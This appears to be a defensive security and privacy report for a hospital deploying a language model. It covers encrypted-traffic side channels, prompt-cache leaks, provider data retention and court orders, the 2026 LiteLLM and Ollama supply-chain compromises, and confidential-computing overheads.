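Chat services usually stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. If each token travels in its own message, the message sizes reveal the token lengths, and the gaps between messages show how long the model took. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an AI assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) reports inferring the language and topic of conversations on the ChatGPT website from the timing and size of encrypted messages.

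In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested how widespread the problem was. They wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and sent each version 100 times to 28 models from major providers, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

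The researchers scored each classifier by averaging its precision over all levels of recall. Recall is the share of money-laundering conversations that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about money laundering. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives scores above 98% for all 17, but only 12 are that high in its table.) Google's Gemini models scored 82% to 84%, perhaps partly because Google sends many tokens in each message, and Amazon's Nova models scored 71% to 78%.

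### Why rare topics cause false alarms

About half of the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering. On a real network, almost none would be. Suppose an observer records a million conversations about other things and 100 about money laundering, and the classifier finds 20 of the 100. The precision is:

precision = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms)

| Share of other conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
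|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 67% |

A classifier that is right about 99% of ordinary conversations would therefore be almost useless for picking out individuals.

McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to the same ratio of 10,000 to 1. For 17 models, they projected that the classifier would find 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. For eight of these models, the projected precision stayed at 100% even when the classifier found half of the conversations. The projections come from a much smaller test, and the researchers advise interpreting them conservatively.

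The published figures suggest how small the test was. At 50% recall, the projected precision for four models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, drops to 10.5%. A single false alarm among 2,343 ordinary questions, a fifth of the total, would produce exactly that figure:

10,000 ÷ 2,343 ≈ 4.27 false alarms for every target conversation

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5%

So a precision of 100% probably means that the classifier made no mistakes on about 2,343 questions. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in 780 would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on that many. With that error rate and 20% recall, its precision on a real network would be about 1.5%. The experiment shows that the topic leaks, but it was too small to show that an observer could reliably pick out one conversation in 10,000.

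McDonald and Bar Or point out that an observer could do better by watching the same person over many conversations. A government that only wanted a list of people to investigate might also tolerate many false alarms, even though they would harm the people wrongly listed. According to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, there was no indication that anyone had used the method outside research.

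### Padding and what still leaks

The researchers told the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. All the results above predate the fixes.

OpenAI and Microsoft chose padding, which adds a random amount of meaningless text to each message so that its size no longer matches the token's. The internet company Cloudflare had done the same in 2024 after Weiss and colleagues' study. Providers can also send several tokens at once or mix in fake messages. McDonald and Bar Or measured all three on GPT-4o mini, a model that was unusually hard to protect:

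| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding (Microsoft's service) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Five tokens per message (OpenAI's service, simulated) | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake messages (OpenAI's service, simulated) | 98.1% | 93.3% |

McDonald and Bar Or found that sending five tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models they tried. Fake messages typically doubled or tripled the traffic. A drop of four or five points can matter a great deal when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, one model with a score of 93.4% had a projected precision of only 2.3% when the classifier found a tenth of the target conversations. They concluded that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attack methods, but not from better ones.

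Later work partly supports that conclusion. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that padding and grouping tokens have made Weiss and colleagues' original method ineffective. However, *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying an AI application and found full defences in only one. Most companies that build on somebody else's model cannot add padding, because it requires changing how a service streams its answers.

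In tests on medical and legal applications, the system recovered on average about 70% of the information in each conversation, by a measure that credits similar phrases and meaning as well as exact words. The observer had to know which model was answering and be able to use the same application to collect examples. Hospital staff, contractors or patients might have that access. A hospital's discharge summaries also resemble one another, so they are probably easier to guess than general conversation.

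*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) reports results from 60,000 exchanges with ten small open-weight models. Using only the encrypted answers, a classifier identified which of six kinds of task the user had set, such as summarising or writing code, 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The abstract gives 76.7%, which does not match the results in the main text. The researchers also recorded teams of AI agents working together and, about 85% of the time, could tell which of ten kinds of task a team was doing.

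The researchers took these measurements on their own server, which had no padding and no ordinary internet traffic to obscure the timing. The results provide little evidence of how well ChatGPT's defences work, but an organisation that runs a model itself and streams the answers without protection could be exposed in the same way.

A hospital can avoid much of this leak by requesting the finished summary in one piece, since no doctor needs to watch it appear word by word. An observer would still see the summary's total size and how long it took, which is much less information. Even so, earlier research that McDonald and Bar Or cite found that total response time can reveal, for example, the language a model is translating into.

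### What other customers can learn

Customers of a hosted service share its machines, and providers save money by reusing work between requests. As a model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate results for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same text, the provider can use prompt caching, which stores the results for that text from the first prompt and reuses them for the second. The second customer gets an answer sooner, and the shorter wait can reveal that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

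In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent long prompts of random letters, which nobody else could plausibly have sent, and compared response times between accounts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared at least one cache among all their customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI this affected a model that converts text into numbers for searching. OpenAI's chat model shared a cache only within each organisation, as did Anthropic.

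The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting their policy. OpenAI fixed its shared cache before the paper came out.

A fast response confirms a guess about how someone else's prompt begins, but it does not reveal the rest. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct prompts token by token and could not do it in practice, because they could not reliably detect one extra matching token and each attempt put the attacker's own guess into the cache, which spoiled the next measurement. They warn that prompts built from a known template would be easier to guess. A hospital's prompts might be an example, if they all start with the same instructions and a form for the patient's details.

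Researchers have had more success with servers under their own control. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) cites three attacks that succeeded up to 100% of the time against unprotected installations of vLLM and SGLang, depending on the type of cache and prompt. On an NVIDIA A100 card, the first token arrived in 22% of the usual time when the prompt was in the cache. That difference is easy to measure on a nearby server, but ordinary internet delays make it much harder to detect.

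The usual remedy is to keep each customer's cache separate. Addagada does this by mixing a secret value for each customer into the labels of the stored results, so identical prompts from two customers no longer match. This measure alone stopped the attacks in 1,000 simulated trials, but Addagada did not test it against real attacks. *CachePrune* (2026) proposes sharing only the parts of prompts that are not sensitive. This would save more computing than separate caches, but its protection depends on software correctly recognising what is sensitive, which could be difficult in a medical note where an unusual job or village identifies the patient.

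Cache separation between customers can fail when a broker sits between them and the provider. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. All three kept the caches of different accounts separate when customers used them directly. Two customers who went through OpenRouter, however, shared a cache at each provider, because OpenRouter used its own account and its customers looked like a single organisation.

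At Groq, every test request got results from another customer's cache, compared with 4.8% of requests at OpenAI. At Fireworks, the sharing showed up clearly in response times. It disappeared when customers supplied their own account with the provider through OpenRouter's settings. Fahey reported the sharing to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after receiving an invitation.

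Fahey warns that attackers could go on to reconstruct other people's prompts, citing a method from Gu and colleagues, who had failed to make it work on real services. The confirmed finding is only that one OpenRouter customer could tell that another had recently sent a prompt with a particular long beginning. OpenRouter handles the text of every prompt it passes on, so a hospital worried about this leak should first ask whether it needs a broker.

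Graphics memory has also leaked data between programs. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed *LeftoverLocals*, a flaw in graphics chips from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination. It let one program read data that another had left in a small, fast area of the chip's memory. On one AMD card, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time the chip ran a piece of work, enough for the researchers to follow another user's conversation with a language model. As with Rowhammer, the attacker needed to run a program on the same machine. The tests did not find the problem on NVIDIA's chips, according to CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws. Those chips run many of the large hosted services, so the flaw was mainly a concern for shared workstations, laptops and phones.

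### What the provider stores and who may look

The provider of a hosted service normally has to process prompts as readable text. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes strong encryption for data in transit and in storage, and some customers can control the keys. These measures protect against someone who taps a cable or steals a disk, but the software that runs the model can still read the text. Special hardware can restrict who else on the machine can read it.

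Most business customers' prompts also stay on the provider's systems for a while. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives a 30-day limit for its API, with exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy and features that store files for the customer. Consumer accounts have different terms. If a provider trains on stored conversations, fragments could reappear in a later model's answers, as memorised books do.

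OpenAI and Anthropic offer some business customers zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers after responding. Customers need the provider's approval, and both companies still keep some data. Anthropic stores the results of its safety classifiers and can keep prompts and answers where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic's arrangement covers its API and products that use a customer's API key, such as Claude Code, but not its other products unless the customer negotiates that separately. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them, according to *Our commitment to zero data retention*.

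Anthropic now also requires customers with zero retention to turn on data retention before using certain models, which it designates as covered. Which company stores the text depends on how the customer buys access. If the hospital uses a covered model through Amazon Bedrock, the text stays with Amazon, and if it uses Google's Agent Platform, the text stays with Google. Under a separate offering called Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the data itself.

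Providers want these records because some misuse can be detected only by looking across several conversations. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect such patterns automatically without letting its staff see the prompts or answers. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) presents it as a direct challenge to Anthropic's 30-day policy. OpenAI planned to start introducing the system in September and to release a technical paper with it. The system could stop people from reading the conversations, but OpenAI's software would still analyse them.

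People may read stored prompts when a provider suspects abuse. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* (July 2025 version) acknowledges that some Azure OpenAI customers may not want Microsoft to store their prompts for human review, or may not have the right to allow it. A hospital may well lack that right, because patients who agreed to treatment did not necessarily agree to let Microsoft's reviewers read their notes. Customers in either position can ask for modified monitoring.

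The amount of human review is in dispute. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). No court has yet tested these allegations.

### When a court wants the logs

A court or other legal authority can order a provider to keep data beyond its stated retention period. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other news organisations, a US court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data". OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order ignored the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*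 reports that the order covered temporary chats and answers sent to paying API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for only 30 days. For a hospital, the stored output would include patient summaries containing diagnoses and medication.

The duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement set out in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue saving the output of accounts linked to websites the news organisations had named.

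The news organisations then obtained some of OpenAI's ChatGPT logs. OpenAI had offered to search a sample of 20 million and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. In November 2025 the court instead ordered it to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed, because a complete analysis required even logs that seemed irrelevant, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reported that a second judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. In March the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

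The people whose conversations were in the sample had no part in the dispute. Removing names helps, but a detailed account of an illness can still identify the patient. A provider cannot hand over a conversation it never stored, which is the strongest practical argument for zero retention where a hospital can get it.

### Which observers remain after self-hosting

If the hospital runs Qwen3.8-27B on rented machines, Alibaba does not receive the hospital's prompts merely because it trained the model. The hosted service no longer logs, reviews or retains the prompts, and they no longer share a cache with other customers' prompts. The cloud provider may still have access, and a court could order it to hand over what it stores.

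The network operator can also still observe the traffic, because the notes travel between the hospital and the cloud. The hospital could even lose some protection by setting up its own server. OpenAI and Microsoft have added padding to their streamed answers, and the hospital would have to arrange an equivalent defence itself or turn streaming off.

If the hospital runs the model on its own machines, it no longer exposes prompts to a cloud provider, and traffic from doctors in the building need not cross the internet. A doctor working from home still sends encrypted messages through an internet provider. The hospital's network team can see the internal traffic in both cases.

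The hospital's staff share the server with one another. The caching attacks that Addagada cites worked against vLLM and SGLang, which a hospital might install, and neither program accounts for the fact that a receptionist should not learn what the psychiatric ward is asking. Gu and colleagues consider the risk within one organisation slight, since the organisation chooses its members, but suggest separating groups of employees who have access to different information. A hospital could give each department its own cache and let only administrators run other programs on the server.

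Administrators can read everything on a machine that the hospital owns, and a self-hosted system can keep prompts for longer than a provider would if nobody sets a limit. Hosted services can also keep some data for a long time. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a compliance feature for business customers that stores transcripts of some staff sessions for six years by default, compared with 30 days for ordinary API data. The period for those sessions is also 30 days for organisations that have set up Anthropic's arrangements for American health data.

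An employer can also monitor AI use without reading the prompts or answers. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes software on employees' computers that detects when a program contacts an AI service and then starts running commands. The software identifies the program and the user more reliably than analysis of encrypted traffic does, without inferring the topic of the conversation.

Logs that contain prompts are also copies of patients' notes. An outsider could read them if someone left the database unsecured, and a court could demand them from the hospital, as one did from OpenAI. But the hospital may need some of them, for example to find out why a summary left out an allergy. It could keep records of who used the model and when for as long as its audit rules require, and delete the prompts and answers once a doctor has checked the summary and the period for complaints has passed.

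## How do flaws in serving software expose hosted and self-hosted models?

A mistake in the software that runs a model can expose a hospital's patient notes even if the hospital has picked a sound model and kept its logs short. Hosted services and self-hosting organisations often use the same open-source programs, so many flaws affect both. The two arrangements differ mainly in who has to fix a flaw, how quickly they fix it, and how many organisations a single failure affects.

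### The layers between a model and its user

Serving software such as vLLM is also called an inference server. Many organisations put a gateway in front of it to receive requests from all their applications, check who sent them and pass each one to a suitable model. Teams use LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, to put OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and local models behind one interface, with budgets and logs (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). The gateway needs a key for every provider it connects to. Anyone who breaks into it therefore gets access to all of those accounts, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*.

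Operators usually run these programs in containers. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and separates it from other programs on the same machine, though they all share one operating system. Orchestration software, such as Kubernetes, starts and stops containers across many machines and gives them the passwords and keys they need.

| Layer | What an intruder could read | What an intruder could change |
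|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Weights, prompts and answers | The answers, or the model that produces them |
| Gateway | All the text that passes through it, and the providers' keys | Prompts, answers and the choice of model |
| Container | Whatever the program inside can read; more if the separation fails | That program and its files |
| Orchestration | The passwords and keys of every service it manages | Any of those services |
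| Stored credentials | Whatever they open, such as a database of notes | The same, if they allow writing |

A gateway can also leak or alter data without an intruder. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy users' keys, unencrypted, into its logs when a customer had added a certain kind of safety filter. The company did not know how long this had gone on. In July one of its updates rearranged the instructions in some requests to Claude. The answers stayed correct, and the only signs of the change were a drop in cache use and higher bills. The customers who complained were spending two to three times as much per day for the same work.

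### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, has no built-in login, according to *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), an academic study of exposed servers. This does little harm while only the owner's computer can reach the server. If the owner opens it to the internet, anyone who finds it can send prompts and create, copy or delete models. An outsider could, for example, replace a hospital's model with a different one under the same name.

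Researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2%, or about 735, had a web login (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). The rest were not necessarily open to everyone, because a server without a login page can still require a key before it answers. Mysterium VPN also has a commercial interest in making exposed computers sound alarming, because it sells private internet connections.

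SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a larger survey, which the security company's researchers ran with the internet-scanning firm Censys. Over 293 days they found 175,000 computers running Ollama in 130 countries. That total includes computers that appeared only briefly, such as a laptop exposed for an afternoon. The 23,000 computers that accounted for most of the activity are a better guide to how many servers stay open. Nearly half of the 175,000 were set up to let the model run code or contact other systems, so a stranger's prompt could trigger those actions.

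Neither count shows how many servers accept requests from strangers. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) tested this by sending unauthenticated requests to a sample of 384 Ollama services. Of these, 289 (75%) returned a list of installed models and 220 (57%) generated text. If the sample was random, the 57% figure is accurate to within about five percentage points. Some of the remaining servers may have been offline or broken rather than protected. If the 57% also held for SentinelLABS's core of 23,000, about 13,000 servers would have generated text for anyone.

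Many of these servers probably belong to hobbyists and hold nothing sensitive. A hospital can avoid the problem by making its inference server reachable only through a gateway that requires a login.

### A flaw that leaked memory

In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that it called Bleeding Llama. The flaw let anyone who could reach a server read parts of its memory, which might contain system prompts, keys and other users' conversations. It scored 9.1 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, according to a guide by NewMaxx (2026). Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, well above SentinelLABS's total.

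Ollama had released a fix on 25 February but did not describe it as a security update in the release notes. Many organisations rely on official identifiers to decide what to patch, and the flaw did not receive one until 28 April, 62 days later. Cyera disclosed the flaw a week after that. A hospital that waited for a security warning instead of installing every update would have stayed exposed for more than two months after the fix was released, without knowing it.

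Automatic updates would have helped with this flaw, but Ollama's automatic updater for Windows was also flawed. At the end of April, the security firm Striga and Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, disclosed that the updater did not really check the signature on a new version. An attacker could combine this with a second flaw to install a program that ran unnoticed.

### The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

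An organisation can also install a malicious update from the correct source. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. They had already broken into Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's automated testing and release system. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces that break-in to a stolen access token. Trivy's maker replaced its credentials after the theft, but not all at once, and the attackers kept some access. LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers then bypassed the release system and uploaded the packages directly through a maintainer's account.

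The altered packages collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials from the computers that installed them, and sent these credentials to the attackers. According to SOCRadar, they included keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. The second version, published 13 minutes after the first, ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. Some victims may not have known they had LiteLLM, because other AI packages install it automatically. A stolen key could give attackers access to an organisation's stored weights and prompts, although the packages did not target these.

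A programming error made the attackers' code keep starting new copies of itself until computers ran out of memory. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, one such crash led staff at the company FutureSearch to the package at 11:48 UTC. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how Callum McMahon, who reported the package to PyPI, used Claude to confirm that the code was malicious and to find the right address for the report. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public warning on GitHub with spam and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it.

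Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, a figure SOCRadar repeats. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and Integrity360 puts the end at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the first upload. If 40 minutes were right, the packages would have been gone by 11:19, before FutureSearch noticed the crash. PyPI also did not receive its first report from a user until 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI's figure is the most reliable, since its staff blocked the packages. An organisation that checked only packages installed in the first 40 minutes could have missed an infection, though LiteLLM advised users to check everything installed until 16:00.

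Users downloaded the altered versions more than 119,000 times:

119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 per minute

LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations were set to take the latest version, while the rest had pinned an older one. LiteLLM's official container image also used pinned versions, so organisations that ran it were not affected. Customers of the company's hosted gateway were not affected either.

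### How many organisations it affected

The best-known victim of the LiteLLM supply chain attack is Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion that hires experts to help train AI models for companies such as OpenAI. Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It said it was one of thousands of firms affected (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*).

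The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the attack potentially affected more than 2,500 organisations. According to CPO Magazine, CloudSEK warned that this figure is a reconstruction of which organisations were exposed and does not prove that attackers broke into all of them. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the records and found that for 2,085 (95%), the attackers had begun collecting data before 24 March. Those organisations must first have lost data through Trivy, because the altered LiteLLM packages did not exist yet.

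The remaining 103 organisations first appeared in the records on the day of the LiteLLM attack. LiteLLM may have had more victims, since some of the earlier 2,085 may also have installed the package and the records cover only files that researchers obtained. But headlines that blame LiteLLM for 2,500 victims mostly describe damage from the Trivy attack. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the European Union's security team, was highly confident that attackers had also used the Trivy attack to get into a European Commission cloud account and take about 92 gigabytes of data.

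### A second compromise in October

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system and began signing its container images. On 21 October that system built, signed and published another malicious version.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone at the company accidentally published in May. LiteLLM removed the file but forgot to revoke the key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter an internal tool, where they found an access token with full control over the company's code. Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to release fixes faster. The attacker started the release with one engineer's stolen token and approved it with another's. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have switched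 the rule off anyway, but that would have been easier to notice.

According to Cornelißen's times, the package was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. The infected container images stayed up for almost another hour while LiteLLM woke the people who could remove them. The official image had protected its users in March, but in October the image labelled "latest" was infected. LiteLLM's own process had signed it, so a signature check would have been little help. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, so there is no longer one for intruders to steal.

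The October malware also took providers' keys from the gateway's own database. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials gave access to. Criminals who do this run AI services at the victim's expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. Australian police have charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack.

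PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes a computer ignore any package version published in, say, the last three days. That would have blocked every malicious LiteLLM version, since none stayed available for three hours. But it also delays fixes. Some update tools exempt security fixes from the wait if they can identify them. Such a tool would probably still have delayed an update like Ollama's in February, which nobody had labelled as a security fix.

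### When customers share a provider's machines

A hospital that buys a hosted service leaves most of this work to the provider, but it shares the provider's systems with other customers. In 2024, Wiz showed that at three companies, one customer could break through the barriers separating it from the others.

In April Wiz reported that it had uploaded a model containing its own code to Hugging Face's hosted inference service and gained access to the shared cluster that could have let it reach other customers' private models. This was separate from the 2026 intrusion by AI agents. In May Wiz described a similar route into Replicate, which runs models for customers, that could have let it read other customers' prompts and change the answers they received. In July it disclosed that an ordinary customer of SAP's AI Core service could have become an administrator of the shared cluster and obtained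 other customers' files and cloud keys.

The three companies fixed the problems before Wiz published them, and there is no public evidence that criminals found them first. Each attack depended on Wiz running its own code on the provider's machines, which these platforms allow because customers bring their own models. A hospital choosing a provider could therefore ask whether other customers can run their own models or code on the same machines.

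Separation can also fail in software that many providers share. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics cards. A malicious container could exploit the flaw to take over the whole machine. Customers of cloud companies that used the toolkit had to rely on those companies to install NVIDIA's fix.

Outsiders can sometimes reach a hosted service's data without being customers. In January 2025 Wiz found a DeepSeek database on the open internet with no password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and anyone who found it could have read or changed its contents. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it, but outsiders can't tell whether somebody else had found it earlier. The mistake was much like leaving an Ollama server open, but it exposed the users of a large public service instead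 of one organisation.

In a comparable failure at OpenAI, a fault in an open-source component of ChatGPT exposed some active users' names, email addresses and payment details to others, according to Moia and colleagues.

Customers of a hosted service also install software to send it requests. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package, which developers use to reach the company's models, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly, without the package. A hospital that had installed the malicious version could have had credentials stolen from its own computers even though it ran no model there.

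### Who repairs a flaw, and how far it spreads

The provider of a hosted service can protect every customer by installing a fix once, but customers cannot speed up the fix and often learn of a flaw only after it has been repaired. SAP took from late January to mid-May 2024 to fix everything Wiz had reported, partly because Wiz found a way around an early fix. SAP's customers could do little in the meantime because they did not know about the flaws.

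On rented machines, the cloud company normally patches the hardware and the software that separates tenants, while the hospital patches its inference server, gateway and containers. On its own machines, the hospital has to patch all of these, so how quickly it gets a fix depends on whether someone there is watching for releases. LiteLLM now gives some organisations fixes for its most severe flaws privately before publishing them. Customers on its private enterprise release also escaped the October attack.

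Self-hosting limits the reach of a configuration error, because a hospital that leaves its own server open exposes only its own patients, while a provider's mistake can expose everyone who uses the service. It protects much less against a flaw in shared software, as the tens of thousands of LiteLLM downloads show, and a small IT department may take longer than a large provider to notice such a flaw.

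The hospital can prepare for both kinds of failure by giving its gateway as few keys as possible, setting a spending limit on each, and keeping a list of the keys each server can access. If it installs a malicious update, staff will have to replace every key on the list, including any they removed from a file but never revoked, because stolen keys still work after the package is deleted.

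## Can hardware keep a cloud provider from reading or changing a model?

A cloud company's administrators can normally read the memory of the machines a hospital rents from it, even if the hospital patches its own software promptly. Encrypting the disks and the network connection doesn't prevent this, because an ordinary processor keeps data unencrypted in memory while working on it. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts a program's memory and blocks all other software from it, including the software the cloud company uses to manage the machine.

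### From an encrypted model to a running one

Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Protecting the whole virtual machine is easier to use, but the customer has to trust that entire operating system. Intel plans to drop SGX in favour of TDX after a coming generation of server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

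Chrapek and colleagues set out a procedure for an organisation that puts its own model on a rented machine. For the hospital, it would work as follows:

1. The hospital encrypts its model and keeps the key. It asks the cloud provider for a confidential machine and specifies the software to load.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware calculates a digest of that software, called the measurement.
3. The hospital requests an attestation report, which contains the measurement and a public key for sending secrets to the machine. The hardware signs the report.
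4. A verification service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip. The hospital compares the measurement with the value it expected.
5. If both checks succeed, the hospital sends the decryption key, and the machine can load the model.
6. Doctors connect directly to the protected machine and send their notes.

The central steps are:

measurement = hash(software loaded at the start)

report = sign(measurement and public key, key held by the hardware)

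If the cloud provider had added a program that copied prompts, the measurement would be different and the hospital would not release the key. If the weights arrive after the machine has started, the measured software also has to check their digest. The hospital needs a verification service it has reason to trust, since a provider that vouches for its own machines adds little assurance. Chrapek and colleagues recommend that an outside party at least attest the provider's verification service.

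Large models usually run on graphics cards, and NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to them. It encrypts data travelling between the processor and the card, and the card produces its own attestation report. *C8s* (2026) explains that trust in the combined report still depends on the processor, so an attack on the processor can also undermine claims about the card.

The protection depends on the GPU's generation. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, point out that NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its memory or the direct links between GPUs. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypts both.

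### Why weights and prompts need different guarantees

A hospital that runs its own fine-tuned model owns the weights and chooses the software. It needs to know that nobody else can read or change the weights, and it can check the attestation measurement itself. Its doctors and patients already trust it with clinical notes.

In a hosted service, the company that owns the weights also writes the software, which can save every customer's prompts even if it runs in perfectly protected memory. Attestation identifies the program, which helps customers only if they know what that program does. They therefore need published code, or an auditor's report on it, and a way to confirm that this code produces the attested measurement.

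Because AI companies are reluctant to publish such code, Chrapek and colleagues suggest standard serving programs whose digests anyone could check. A company could then keep its weights secret while proving how its software handles prompts.

The customer's encrypted connection also has to end inside the TEE. If it ends earlier, at a gateway or load balancer, the customer may not be able to check the attestation.

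When a developer installs a secret model in a hospital's own building, the hospital becomes the operator that the developer doesn't trust with the weights. The hospital also wants to keep its notes from the developer. A single trusted execution environment (TEE) could protect both the weights and the notes, provided that each side has checked the software inside it.

### What the protection costs

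In 2024, Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models on a server with Intel Xeon Gold 6530 processors, using prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128. They report in their abstract that the overhead was below 10%, but TDX reached 11.1% in one configuration when compared with a machine running without virtualisation. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine, which a cloud customer would probably rent otherwise, TDX added 3.1% to 7.5%. Every configuration produced its next token in considerably less than the 200 milliseconds or so that a person takes to read a word.

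In later tests of graphics cards, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the speed of the same machine with protection on and off (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). They work for Confidential.ai, and they assumed the protection was secure rather than testing it.

| Work | Model | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2 7B and 13B | Intel processor with SGX | 4.6–6.6% |
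| The same | The same | Intel processor with TDX | 5.8–11.1% |
| Chrapek and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 2 | Two Intel processors with TDX | 12–24% |
| The same | Llama 2 7B | One H100 card | 4.4–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | Qwen3-8B | One B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| The same | Qwen2.5-72B | One B200, modified software | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| The same | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | Four B200s, modified software | 1.5% |
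| The same | The same | Eight B200s, modified software | About 3% |

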